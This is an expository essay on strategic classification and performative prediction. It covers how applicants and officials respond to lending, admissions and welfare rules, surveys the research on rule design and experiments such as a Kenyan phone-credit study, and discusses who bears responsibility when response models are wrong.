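Delay also makes gaming more tempting. In an extension of the model, people can fake the progress that the fastest possible learner would make, since anything faster would give them away. Suppose faking takes effort equal to the distance covered, which is 0.3 for the person who starts at 0.5. This person prefers to improve honestly if the institution detects at least 16% of fakers when r = 0.1, or about 41% when r = 0.3. Above a certain detection rate nobody fakes, and below it only people at a middling distance from the cut-off do. People just short of the cut-off can reach it honestly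 with little effort, so they have no reason to risk detection.

The main model optimistically assumes that what people learn never fades, so anyone who makes any effort at all eventually becomes a perfect match. In a second extension, people partly slip back towards where they started unless they make the full effort. Nobody then finds it worthwhile to make an effort greater than 0.35, so people who are far from a high standard may never reach it.

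Xie and colleagues applied the model to a synthetic set of 1,000 students' exam scores and to American credit scores. They used the data only for starting points and simulated people's responses with the model, so the results illustrate how delay could matter but don't measure how much real applicants mind waiting.

### People who try to mislead a learning institution

A far-sighted person may also respond to the way an institution learns. For example, suppose a tutoring firm prepares many applicants for a college that updates its cut-off every year. If the firm coaches less this year, it loses 3 units, but the college sees lower scores and sets a lower cut-off next year, which gains the firm 5 units. If the firm gives next year's gains a weight of 0.9, those 5 units are worth 4.5 today, more than the 3 it loses. The firm therefore coaches less, and the college updates its cut-off using scores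 that the firm deliberately lowered.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the institution react more slowly. If the college waits five years before it uses this year's scores, the lower cut-off is worth only 5 × 0.9⁵ = 2.95 units to the firm today, which is less than the firm loses by holding back.

The general result covers every possible way of misleading the institution. Let δ be the weight of the next round relative to this one, and let T = 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly how many rounds ahead people look. If the most anyone can gain in a round is 1, a delay of

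T · ln(T/ε)

rounds ensures that nobody gives up more than ε in the present to influence the future. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 47 rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and five rounds were enough for the tutoring firm, but it shows how quickly the necessary delay grows when people look far ahead.

The institution can keep learning while it waits. It can run 47 copies of its learning procedure in rotation, so that each copy decides every 47th case and learns only from its own cases. It can also keep a rule fixed for a whole batch of decisions, then update it. Either way, people's responses are only approximately the best ones for the current round, so the procedure must tolerate small errors, and Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a standard procedure does.

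Slower learning means more mistakes. For strategic classification, the upper bound on the institution's total loss relative to the best fixed rule grows by a factor of about T^(1/4), ignoring smaller terms, which is about 1.8 when T = 10.

The delay removes the reason to mislead the institution, but people still have a reason to game today's rule because they do whatever brings them the most in the current round. The result matters less for one borrower among thousands, who can hardly move a lender's cut-off, than for a firm that advises many borrowers and might move it. Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of a tutoring school. Their model assumes that qualified people never change their features, so it can't measure how much extra effort the slower rule requires of them.

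### Retraining on people's responses

Most institutions that update a rule do so by refitting it to recent data. *Performative Prediction* analyses when this process settles down. This depends on three quantities: how far the data shift when the rule changes (s), how strongly such a shift changes the direction in which training pushes the rule (b), and how sharply the training loss rises as the rule moves away from its best setting (m). If s · b/m is below 1, retraining approaches a single stable rule, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that rule by at most this factor. With a factor of 0.5, at most about 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

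The theorem requires smooth losses, so it doesn't apply to the lender's mixed population, in which stable cut-offs disappeared. A stable rule also isn't necessarily a good one. A different rule might make fewer mistakes on the data it would produce, but an institution that keeps the stable rule would never see those data.

The basic theory also assumes that a rule always produces the same data, whatever came before it. This assumption fails when people keep skills they gained earlier, or when they remember past rules and respond to them, as in the model of Shao and colleagues.

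A rule can also change how much effort later responses take. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* notes that a school's decisions this year affect future applicants' costs in ways the school can't fully predict. For instance, a lender's cut-off might create a market for advice on raising scores. If that advice reduced the effort per point from 1 unit to 0.8, people would be willing to raise their scores by up to 25 points to get a loan. The cut-off of 80 would then produce 5 bad loans per 100 applicants, although it was right for the effort required when the lender chose it. In the paper's approach, the designer chooses today's rule by considering a range of possible future costs, which itself depends on the rule.

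### Labels that the model made itself

To retrain its model, an institution needs labels that mark past applicants as qualified or unqualified. A lender gets them when borrowers repay or default, but an employer may need an experienced interviewer to judge each applicant. Letting the current model supply the labels is cheaper. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study what happens when people respond to a model that is retrained partly on its own labels.

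Each round of their model works as follows:

1. People see the previous round's rule and change their features to meet it. These changes are real improvement, so someone who reaches new features is as likely to be qualified as anyone else with those features.
2. By the time these people apply, the institution has already retrained its rule. It decides on them with the new rule and records everyone whom that rule accepts as qualified.
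3. It adds these records to its training data, along with a smaller number of new records that humans have labelled. The human-labelled records come from people who haven't responded to any rule.
4. It trains the next rule on all the data collected so far.

The problem starts in the second step. People who respond change their features just enough for the previous rule to accept them, which puts them where its predictions were least certain. Perhaps half of them are qualified, but the new rule tends to be slightly more lenient, so it accepts them all and the institution records them all as qualified. The next rule therefore overestimates how likely people with such features are to be qualified, and accepts people with slightly weaker ones. Applicants then move to the new boundary, and the error repeats.

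Xie and Zhang illustrate one round with ten records. The training data start with four people, two of them qualified. Four new applicants respond to the previous rule, and three of them are then qualified, but the new rule labels all four as qualified. Humans add two more records, one of a qualified person and one of an unqualified person. The data now list seven of the ten people as qualified, but only six are.

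Xie and Zhang prove that the expected acceptance rate rises in every round, provided that the model can fit its training data perfectly and higher feature values always make qualification more likely. If human labels are scarce enough compared with the model's own, the rate approaches 100%. How scarce they must be depends on the population and has no simple formula. In their tests, the institution had 5 human labels for every 100 made by the model, and the acceptance rate tended towards 100% on several datasets.

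Xie and Zhang measure applicants' welfare by the acceptance rate. But if acceptance harms unqualified people, as Góis and colleagues assume, applicants could be worse off when the rate rises.

### Why the qualification rate can fall

A more generous rule also asks less of people. Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 100, people will climb up to 20 points, and the chance of being qualified is the square of the score divided by 100, so that it is 49% at a score of 70 and 25% at 50. Suppose also that retraining gradually lowers the cut-off from 70. The results per 100 people are:

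| Cut-off | Accepted | Qualified after responding |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 35.9 |
| 50 | 70 | 35.1 |
| 30 | 90 | 34.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 33.3 |

At every cut-off except the last, 20 in every 100 people raise their scores, by an average of 10 points. But a 10-point gain improves a person's chances less lower down the scale, and nobody raises their score once the rule accepts everyone.

The theorem requires that, among the people whom the first rule rejects, the chance of being qualified rises at a steady or increasing rate with the features, and that low scores are not more common than higher ones. Under these conditions, the qualification rate never rises again after the first response. It also never falls below its level before anyone responded (33.3 in the table), because responses in this model can only help. People lose only the improvement that the first rule brought about.

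Under these conditions, the gap between the acceptance rate and the qualification rate grows if the human labels are accurate or too generous. If the labels are too harsh, the gap shrinks at first because the two errors partly cancel out, but it may grow again later. An institution that checked the gap only in the early rounds could therefore conclude that retraining was making its rule more accurate.

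### Labelling by probability

Xie and Zhang's fix changes only how the model labels people. The institution draws each label at random using the model's estimated probability that the applicant is qualified, instead of recording every accepted applicant as qualified. An applicant with an estimate of 55% has a 55% chance of being labelled "qualified". On average, the new labels then match the model's existing estimates, so applicants who gather at the boundary no longer make it easier to be accepted.

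This stabilises the process, but it can't correct errors in the human labels. If humans overrate everyone by 10 percentage points, the model will continue to do so.

The tests used two artificial datasets, a third built from German credit records, and a fourth of real credit-approval decisions. In the artificial data with bell-shaped features, humans overrated one group by 10 percentage points and underrated the other by the same amount. Averaged across 100 runs of 15 rounds, acceptance rose every round and the qualification rate fell after the first response. The German data showed the same pattern. Neither of these two datasets meets all the conditions of the theorem on falling qualification, so the effect doesn't seem to depend closely on those conditions. The effect also persisted when people misjudged their chances of acceptance.

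Xie and Zhang simulated all the responses, including those for the real credit data. The tests are good evidence that this way of labelling would raise acceptance if people behaved as assumed, but they don't show that this has happened at any institution. The loop is less likely in lending than in hiring or admissions, because lenders would eventually see defaults that contradict the model's labels.

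### Fairness constraints at every round

Retraining can preserve or hide a human bias between groups. Xie and Zhang consider two groups with identical features and costs, where human labels favour one of them. If the institution uses the model's ordinary labels for both groups, the other group remains at a disadvantage until the rule accepts everyone. The groups are then equal, but the rule is useless. If the institution labels both groups by probability, the gap is permanent.

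A third option is to label only the favoured group by probability. The other group's acceptance rate then rises until it catches up with the favoured group's, and then overtakes it. An institution could track the gap between the two rates and stop retraining when it is smallest, which in one test was after five rounds. But this uses one error to cancel another, and the institution would have to treat the groups differently on purpose.

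A more common approach is to require equal acceptance rates in every round, with a separate cut-off for each group. Xie and Zhang study this for groups that may differ in their features and in how hard those features are to change. They use the noisy response of Jagadeesan and colleagues, in which people slightly misjudge the cut-off. The constraint lowers the disadvantaged group's cut-off, so its members have less reason to improve. If the institution dropped the constraint in the next round, they would still have the lower acceptance rate. Xie and Zhang prove that this always happens if people judge the cut-off accurately enough. Without the constraint, the disadvantaged group in some populations improves so much that it overtakes the other.

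The second half of this result shows that such populations exist, but not that they are common. The comparison also leaves out the equal acceptance that the disadvantaged group gets for as long as the constraint applies. The result is therefore a weak argument against fairness constraints, but a good reason to check whether a group's qualifications, and not only its acceptance rate, are catching up.

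## Measuring how people respond, and who bears the errors

The lender sets its cut-off at 80 because it believes applicants will climb 20 points for a loan. Suppose instead that it believes they will climb r′ points, when they will actually climb r. To accept only people who started at 60 or above, it sets the cut-off at 60 + r′. Everyone who started at 60 + r′ − r or above then reaches it.

If r′ is too high, the lender refuses r′ − r qualified people per 100 applicants. If r′ is too low, it accepts r − r′ unqualified people per 100. A 10-point error in either direction therefore causes 10 mistakes per 100 applicants, but different people bear them.

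The two errors also differ in how much effort applicants must make. Of every 40 qualified people, r′ start below the cut-off and need r′/2 points on average to reach it. Averaged over all qualified people, the social burden is r′²/80, so it rises with the lender's estimate whatever applicants really do. An overestimate therefore denies some qualified applicants a loan and makes others work harder for one. An underestimate hurts the lender, and perhaps the borrowers who default.

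The lender is also more likely to notice bad loans, because they show up in its accounts and refused applicants who would have repaid do not. A lender who revises r′ only after losing money will tend to revise it upwards.

### Paying people in Kenya to change their habits

Past records can't reveal r, so somebody has to change the rule and watch what people do. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones, and some have learned to game these scores. In one case the paper cites, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day.

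Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people instead. It recorded more than 1,000 facts about phone use, such as calls, texts and battery levels. Each week it offered every participant a "challenge", and average payouts were about the size of a typical Kenyan app loan. The experiment had three parts:

1. In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did. This showed their normal habits.
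2. In other weeks, the app paid them for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call (a shilling was worth about one US cent). The behaviour and the amount were random.
3. In the last part, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Chance decided whether the app used an ordinary rule or one designed to withstand gaming, and whether participants saw the rule. Those who saw it also got a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

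The second part measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In the model, a person who normally sends x texts and earns b cents for each one chooses the number x′ that maximises

b · x′ − ½c(x′ − x)²,

where c measures how hard it is to change the number of texts. The best choice is to send b/c more texts than usual. Björkegren and colleagues estimated c at about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A payment of one cent therefore leads a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, but to make only 2 more calls.

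People varied in how easily they could change their behaviour, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. This variation matters more than the average response. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the designer could subtract 29 from each person's total, much as the lender moves its cut-off by 20. But if some people send 60 extra texts and others none, the total partly measures who is good at gaming the rule. When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained part of this variation from their model, it predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than assuming that nobody would respond.

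The robust rule minimises the squared error that remains after people respond as predicted. For income, the ordinary rule paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call, deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text and paid 0.065 cents per incoming text. The robust rule still paid 0.542 cents per outgoing call but deducted only 0.107 cents per outgoing text. It dropped the separate payment for incoming texts and deducted 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, which people found harder to manipulate.

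### What disclosure did to accuracy

The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in payments across all the challenges. An error is the difference between what someone received and what they should have received, given their true income or other characteristic.

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Replacing the hidden ordinary rule with a disclosed robust rule increased the error by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). Disclosing the robust rule increased its error by about 11% compared with keeping it hidden.

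These estimates have changed between versions. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gave 23% and about 8%, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) gave 17% and 6%. The table uses the October 2025 text, and EconPapers lists the published paper in the ninth 2026 issue of the *American Economic Review*. The robust rule did better in every version, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

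The experiment may also exaggerate the general advantage of robust rules. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say in their online appendix that they chose which characteristics to predict partly by whether the two rules differed enough, which tends to favour cases that are sensitive to gaming. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily have arisen by chance. Phone use was also a poor predictor to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence scores. Rules that start out more accurate could lose either more or less from gaming.

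Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a simulation in which people follow the designer's own response model, because the participants could ignore the incentives, misunderstand them or respond in ways nobody had predicted. Many who couldn't see the rule seem to have guessed wrongly. When the rule was hidden, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what it rewarded. When it was disclosed, 75% went the rewarded way, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

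The experiment also tested the response model's forecasts. For the disclosed robust rule, the model predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed ordinary rule, it predicted $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. The model correctly predicted which rule would do better, but it put the advantage at $3.76 when the actual advantage was $0.51. A response model can therefore be good enough to choose between two rules and still greatly overestimate the damage from gaming. A lender who used such a forecast to set a cut-off could easily set it too high.

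These errors are squared, so they count a dollar of underpayment the same as a dollar of overpayment and don't show who was harmed. Participants received an average of $3.96 under the disclosed ordinary rule and $3.54, about 11% less, under the disclosed robust rule, which was more accurate. Some of the difference was presumably money that people had earned by gaming the rule. But a designer would also want to know how many people with high incomes, who should have been paid more, received less because they hadn't changed their habits.

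### Cheaper and more expensive ways to measure

Few institutions could run a study of this size. Björkegren and colleagues planned for 1,500 people and 21,600 person-weeks of data, according to their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance.

The researchers also tried a much cheaper method. They asked 171 people, mostly American online workers but including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's measurements of how hard each behaviour was to change. People thought making an extra call would be about 1.4 times as hard as sending an extra text, but in the experiment it was about 14 times as hard.

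These rough guesses were still useful in one of two simulated tests. For a disclosed rule that predicts income, using cost estimates from the survey reduced the expected error from $3.88 to $3.64, and using those from the experiment reduced it to $3.59, so the survey gave about four fifths of the benefit. In the other test, where the rule predicts intelligence, the survey gave no benefit. A lender could probably do better by asking its own applicants, as in the 100-person survey about college applications.

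A lender may be able to observe each applicant only once. To check whether this matters, Björkegren and colleagues kept one random week of incentives per participant and estimated the costs again. Averaged over many random selections, the new estimates almost exactly matched the originals. A single selection would give a less precise estimate, so the lender would need more people. A lender that already uses a rule also can't observe how people behave without one. It would have to vary the rule at random and infer that behaviour from the differences.

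More complicated response models need more complicated experiments. The controlled experiments that Xie and colleagues outline for their model of studying and cheating would be expensive. For example, one of the model's two main unknowns is q, the chance that studying succeeds. To estimate it, a college needs students who try to improve and cannot cheat, and then a reliable test of whether they became qualified. If q is 30%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 students.

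To estimate ε, the chance of detecting a cheat, the college needs cheats it can identify in some other way, because undetected cheats look like qualified students. If it detects half of all cheats, estimating ε to the same precision takes about 380 of them. The college could recruit volunteers to sit exams as imposters, but they might be more or less careful than people risking a real place. It would also have to repeat the estimate for each group in which ε might differ.

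### When officials do the gaming

An experiment on applicants can miss the people who change the features. Colombia used a poverty score, based on household interviews, to decide who could receive social benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that the number of families just on the eligible side of the cut-off jumped sharply around the time local officials received the formula. The jump was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using the benefits to win votes.

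According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of families who hid their possessions, or borrowed and lent children.

An official who knows the formula and fills in the form can choose an exact score, as New York's teachers could when they graded exams. Most American borrowers cannot do this. If Colombia's designers had paid a sample of families to change their living conditions, they would have learned how hard it is to acquire or give up possessions, but not how easily an official can tick a different box.

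A government that mistook this for gaming by families might tighten the eligibility rule for everyone. Families with a helpful official would still qualify, because the official could record answers that met the new cut-off. Families just inside the old cut-off whose answers had been recorded honestly would be the ones to lose their benefits. Auditing the interviews, or using a formula that officials can't see, would address the problem more directly.

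Small changes in what a form asks can also reveal how people respond. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues found that when a census asked about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey. This is a change in what people say they own, so a designer who assumed they had sold their televisions would greatly overestimate how much effort their response took.

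### A wrong model or none

More data can't correct a model of people's responses that has the wrong form. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study designers who fit a possibly wrong response model and then choose the rule that performs best according to it. They show that the chosen rule's error exceeds that of the best possible rule by at most the sum of two terms. These are misspecification error, which comes from the form of the model and remains however much data the designer collects, and sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow.

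Suppose 70% of the lender's applicants will climb 20 points and the other 30% won't climb at all. The lender assumes everyone will climb the same distance, so when it runs a trial and finds an average climb of 14 points, it sets the cut-off at 74. It makes 8.4 mistakes per 100 applicants. The best cut-off, 80, would produce 6, so the misspecification error is 2.4.

With 100 people in the trial, the average would typically be off by about 0.9 points, which changes the number of mistakes by about 0.4. With 10,000 people, the number of mistakes would change by about 0.04, but the other 2.4 mistakes would remain. To remove those, the lender has to notice that the trial included two kinds of people. It would see this in a simple chart of the results, without recruiting anyone else.

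The wrong model is still much better than none in this case, because a lender who ignored responses and kept the cut-off at 60 would make 14 mistakes instead of 8.4. If only 30% of applicants respond, ignoring responses is better. The average climb is then 6 points, and a cut-off of 66 again produces 8.4 mistakes, while a cut-off of 60 produces only 6. In general, if a share p of applicants responds, the wrong model leads to 40p(1 − p) mistakes and ignoring responses leads to 20p, so the wrong model leads to fewer mistakes whenever more than half of the applicants respond.

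Lin and Zrnic mainly compare using a wrong model with trying many rules and seeing how each performs. Trial and error needs no assumption about how people respond, so it can eventually find a better rule than the wrong model does. But it learns very slowly, and a model that is only moderately wrong can do far better with a realistic amount of data. The comparison of error rates also leaves out the harm done during trial and error, when bad rules are used to make decisions about real applicants.

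### Whose worst case

A designer who can't settle on one response model could plan for the worst of several. Xue and Sun (2024) develop this idea in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*. The designer starts with a best guess about how a rule will change the data, considers every possibility within a chosen distance of that guess, and picks the rule whose worst result is least bad. They prove that this gives some protection when the best guess is wrong, but if the guess is right, the caution can make the rule less accurate.

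Worst-case planning sounds neutral, but the designer has to decide whose losses to count. Suppose the lender knows only that applicants will climb between 10 and 30 points. The worst case for qualified applicants is that people climb just 10 points, because the lender then refuses the most of them. The worst case for the lender's accounts is that people climb 30. The table gives three cut-offs, each of which is the best worst-case choice for a different aim (figures per 100 applicants, except burden):

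| Aim | Cut-off | Most qualified people refused | Most unqualified people accepted | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid refusing qualified people | 70 | 0 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Treat both mistakes equally | 80 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Count a bad loan as four refusals | 86 | 16 | 4 | 8.45 |

All three aims use the same facts and the same range of uncertainty. A lender that says it has planned for the worst case at 86 has protected itself, but as a result qualified applicants are refused more often and have to make more effort.

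Worst-case planning also ignores how likely each case is. If a climb of about 20 points is much more likely than one of 10 or 30, a lender that minimised its average loss could choose a cut-off of about 84, even if it counted one bad loan as equal to four refusals. Under worst-case planning, the cut-off stays at 86. That may be sensible when a single bad outcome would ruin the institution, but few lenders would fail because of 4 or 5 extra defaults among 100 small loans. For an aid agency, the ruinous outcome might be that people in need get nothing, which would be a reason to lower the cut-off.

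### Checks before launch

A designer can find many of these problems before anyone applies, but testing a rule on old records is not enough, because nobody in them has responded to it. In one simulation, which Björkegren and colleagues set up to make gaming very damaging, an ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the training data and 4,198 once people responded. The robust rule had an error of 7.27 on the training data and 6.86 once people responded. A designer who relied on the training data would have chosen the ordinary rule.

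It is better to test every candidate rule with several response models and to report the two kinds of mistake separately. For the lender, this gives (qualified people refused, then unqualified people accepted, per 100 applicants):

| What applicants do | Cut-off of 60 | Cut-off of 70 | Cut-off of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody climbs | 0, 0 | 10, 0 | 20, 0 |
| Everyone climbs up to 10 points | 0, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 0 |
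| Half climb up to 20 points, half don't climb | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| Everyone climbs up to 20 points | 0, 20 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Everyone climbs up to 30 points | 0, 30 | 0, 20 | 0, 10 |

No cut-off is best in every row, but the lender can see that a cut-off of 80 might refuse half of all qualified applicants, while one of 70 would refuse at most a quarter. It can then spend its research budget finding out which rows are realistic.

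The designer should produce the same table for each group, and add the effort that qualified people need. A cut-off of 80 refused a quarter of the qualified people in group B, whose members need twice as much effort per point. If that group makes up a fifth of the applicants, the lender still judges 98% of all applicants correctly, so overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. If the lender doesn't know each group's costs, it can at least check how the results change when one group needs twice as much effort per point.

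A pilot can then show whether people behave as any of the models predict. If the lender is allowed to experiment on applicants, it can apply the new rule to a random sample and keep the old rule for the rest, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the economy for a response to the rule. It should write down its forecasts before the pilot starts and test them on a second rule that it doesn't plan to use, because the Kenyan forecasts were accurate for the robust rule but badly wrong for the ordinary one.

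A successful pilot gives limited evidence of how a full launch will go. Participants in Kenya faced each challenge for a week, which is too short for advisers to start businesses or for tips to spread. A small pilot also misses the effects of competition for limited places. Applicants who know the rule is temporary have less reason to make a change that takes months to benefit them.

### Checks after launch

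Once the rule applies to everyone, the lender can estimate r from the number of people who reach the cut-off. Before launch, 20 of every 100 people scored 80 or above. If applicants climb up to 20 points, 40 will reach 80 after launch. If only 30 do, r is closer to 10, and the lender can lower the cut-off to 70. If 50 do, r is closer to 30, and 10 of those 50 won't repay unless they have become more qualified on the way up. This comparison works even if people don't bunch at the cut-off, but the same kinds of people must apply before and after launch. A rule that discourages people from applying could raise the share above the cut-off even if nobody changed their score.

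A sudden jump at the cut-off is also worth investigating, as the Colombian case shows. The lender should ask who can choose an exact score, and look for a branch, adviser or official shared by the people at the jump. These checks have to continue as long as the rule is in use, because a way of gaming it may spread long after launch.

To find mistaken refusals, the lender can make loans to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the rule would refuse. Applicants who score between 60 and 80 are the most informative, because the response model predicts that nobody will score in that range. If people climb only 10 points, 10 of every 100 applicants will score between 60 and 70, and all of them would repay. Lending to one in ten of these people means making one loan per 100 applicants. If these borrowers repay, the lender knows that its cut-off is too high, and it can count the mistaken refusals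 separately for each group.

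## Who is responsible for outcomes the model missed

Suppose the lender learns from its random loans that applicants raise their scores by only 10 points to get a loan, not the 20 it assumed. With its cut-off at 80, it has been refusing 10 qualified people in every 100 applicants. The designer can say that the calculation was right given the response model, the lender can say that it trusted the designer, and both can point out that the model came from published research.

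Researchers sometimes warn their readers. Xie and colleagues, who modelled the choice between studying and cheating, end their paper with a broader impact statement, which covers possible effects on society. They believe their framework can promote socially responsible machine learning, but add that using it requires certain assumptions and an estimation procedure, "which may bring unexpected social outcomes".

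### What the warning asks of anyone

Xie and colleagues don't say which outcomes they have in mind, whom these might harm or who should look out for them. A college that reads the statement learns only that it should be careful. However, it can no longer excuse itself by claiming that the researchers vouched for the results.

A more specific warning would shift more of the responsibility to the college. In this model, a high chance that studying succeeds is a reason to lower the cut-off, so a college that overrates its students' chances could set the cut-off too low and admit many who studied and failed. A college that had been warned of this and still guessed at the success rate would have little defence.

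Users also depend on researchers to get details right that no general warning covers. To estimate ε, the share of cheats that the college detects, Xie and colleagues divide the share of all applicants whom the college catches cheating by the share of unqualified applicants who cheat. These two shares refer to different populations. Only unqualified applicants cheat in their model, so if 40% of applicants are qualified and the college detects half of all cheats, the printed formula gives 30% instead of 50%.

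The error could reverse a decision. If studying succeeds 60% of the time, q + ε is really 1.1 and a higher cut-off always leads to more cheating. The college would instead calculate 0.9, and might raise its cut-off to reduce cheating. Anyone who worked through the derivation could find the error, but a college that bought software built on the formula probably wouldn't.

Researchers who publish a model are responsible for its mathematics, for stating its assumptions where readers will see them, and for correcting mistakes. They don't choose where it is used. Publishing only models that are safe to apply as they stand would also be a loss, since it took a very simple model to show why a higher cut-off burdens qualified people. Whoever applies a model to real applicants is also responsible for checking whether those applicants behave as the model assumes. A researcher who advises a lender or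 sells it software shares that responsibility.

### The case against the designer

Designers have little excuse for not expecting people to respond to predictions. *Performative Prediction* traces this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described. How people will respond is harder to foresee. A designer in 2015 could have expected that some applicants would climb less than 20 points, or that a point would take some of them twice the effort. Nobody could reasonably have expected the designer to plan for free advice from chatbots. It seems fair to hold designers responsible for the errors they could have listed beforehand, and for noticing the others once they appear.

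The designer also chose the number 20. That isn't a fault in itself, since ignoring responses would have been a choice too, but it creates a duty to give a reason. Keeping the mathematics tractable is a good reason in a research paper, but a refused applicant has no cause to accept it from a lender.

Responsibility also depends on who could have discovered the problem. The designer could have surveyed 100 people or run the rule against several response models. Applicants can't do either because they have no access to the rule, the records or the other applicants. How much testing a designer owes people depends on what is at stake for them and what the test costs, so a small credit union doesn't have to repeat the Kenyan experiment. But it can't simply wait for contrary evidence. *Performative Prediction* points out that once retraining has settled on a stable rule, the data that the rule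 produces don't refute it, so a designer who saw no sign of a problem may have had no way to detect one.

### Power over people who cannot leave

An applicant who can get an equally good loan elsewhere doesn't have to care about this lender's assumptions. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can move the people it deals with. Let z(u) be person u's present data, and let z_f(u) be the data that the same person would have if the firm adopted rule f. The firm's performative power is

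P = the largest value, over all rules f open to the firm, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

If we count only increases from the scores the lender's applicants had before anyone responded, any single cut-off from 20 to 100 leads 20 in every 100 applicants to climb by an average of 10 points, which is 2 points per applicant overall. If the lender could set a personal cut-off for each applicant, it could ask everyone for 20 points more than they had, or as many as the scale allows, and the average climb would be 18 points. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's power is greatest when it can personalise its decisions completely.

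Outside options reduce that power. If another lender offers a loan worth 15 units and asks for no effort, people will put in at most 5 units of effort to get one worth 20. The first lender then needs a cut-off of only 65 to keep out unqualified applicants, and the social burden falls from 5 to about 0.3.

Competition can remove a lender's power to change applicants' behaviour. Suppose a bad loan costs a lender four times what a good one earns. A lender with no competitors would choose a cut-off of 80. If two lenders offer the same loan and applicants go to whichever has the lower cut-off, each undercuts the other until both reach 70, where the profit from 40 good loans just covers the loss from 10 bad ones. Neither can change applicants' behaviour by raising its cut-off, because they would go to its rival. The burden is a quarter of what it was, but 10 borrowers per 100 default.

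A firm without power can still be part of a market that harms people. Hardt and colleagues treat high power as a reason to investigate, and say that showing harm takes further argument. One way to make that argument is to measure the distance between a person's old and new features by the effort the change takes. A firm's power over people's features is then its power to impose effort on them.

The measure helps assign responsibility because it bounds how much a firm can gain by anticipating people's responses. A firm can fit its rule to people as they are, or choose the rule that will do best once they have responded. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth measures of error, the second approach can improve on the first by at most a fixed multiple of P. A firm with little power therefore gains little from modelling how people will respond. A lender that says it had to raise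 its cut-off by 20 points because of how applicants would respond can't also say that they were free to ignore it.

The power is greatest where people have no alternative. A family that needs state benefits can't apply to a different state. Even where there are many lenders, borrowers may have less choice than they seem to. In the model, firms that coordinate regain the power of a monopoly, and lenders who all use the same credit score may come close to that without any agreement between them.

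Outsiders can sometimes measure this power without the firm's cooperation. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, about 21% of the click rate in the second position. This increase gives a lower bound on the search company's power over what people click. The calculation doesn't require knowing the company's model or aims, but it assumes that the advertisements one person sees don't affect what others do. A regulator could study a change in a lender's rule in a similar way.

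### What applicants answer for

The lender can object that it would need no defence if applicants didn't try to change their scores. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) take this objection seriously, but they use the word "gaming" without blame and write that the motives for it range from parasitic to noble. Students are gaming when they take a crash course for a college entrance test, and so are future home buyers who start using credit cards only to build a record of paying them off.

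Gaming still harms people who don't do it because, in Bambauer and Zarsky's account, they subsidise those who do. Some lack the money or information to game, and others won't lie on a form even when the lie is legal and seems to harm nobody. With the lender's cut-off at 80, a qualified person who starts at 65 and refuses on principle to game the score gets no loan.

The unqualified applicants whose gaming the lender guards against share responsibility for that refusal, but each bears only a little, because no single applicant moves the cut-off. An applicant who deceives the lender bears more, so inventing an income is worse than opening a credit line that the lender's own rule rewards. Once the cut-off is at 80, only qualified people in the example still raise their scores. The lender now requires this of them, so it can hardly blame them for gaming.

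Blame is also a poor guide to harm. Bambauer and Zarsky expect people to call gaming "cheating" when the poor do it and "shrewd" when the well-off do. Defences against gaming can also harm people who took no part in it. If a designer gives more weight to facts that are hard to change, such as postcode or occupation, the errors may shift to people in poor neighbourhoods or manual jobs. Frequent rule changes deter casual gamers but reward those who have the resources to keep working out the new rules.

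An institution that cites gaming as its reason for burdening applicants should at least show that they can game its rule. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, argues that people can game a rule in only a narrow range of situations, even when the institution discloses a good deal. Whether they can depends partly on how closely the recorded facts are tied to what the decision is about, and on how easily people can change those facts.

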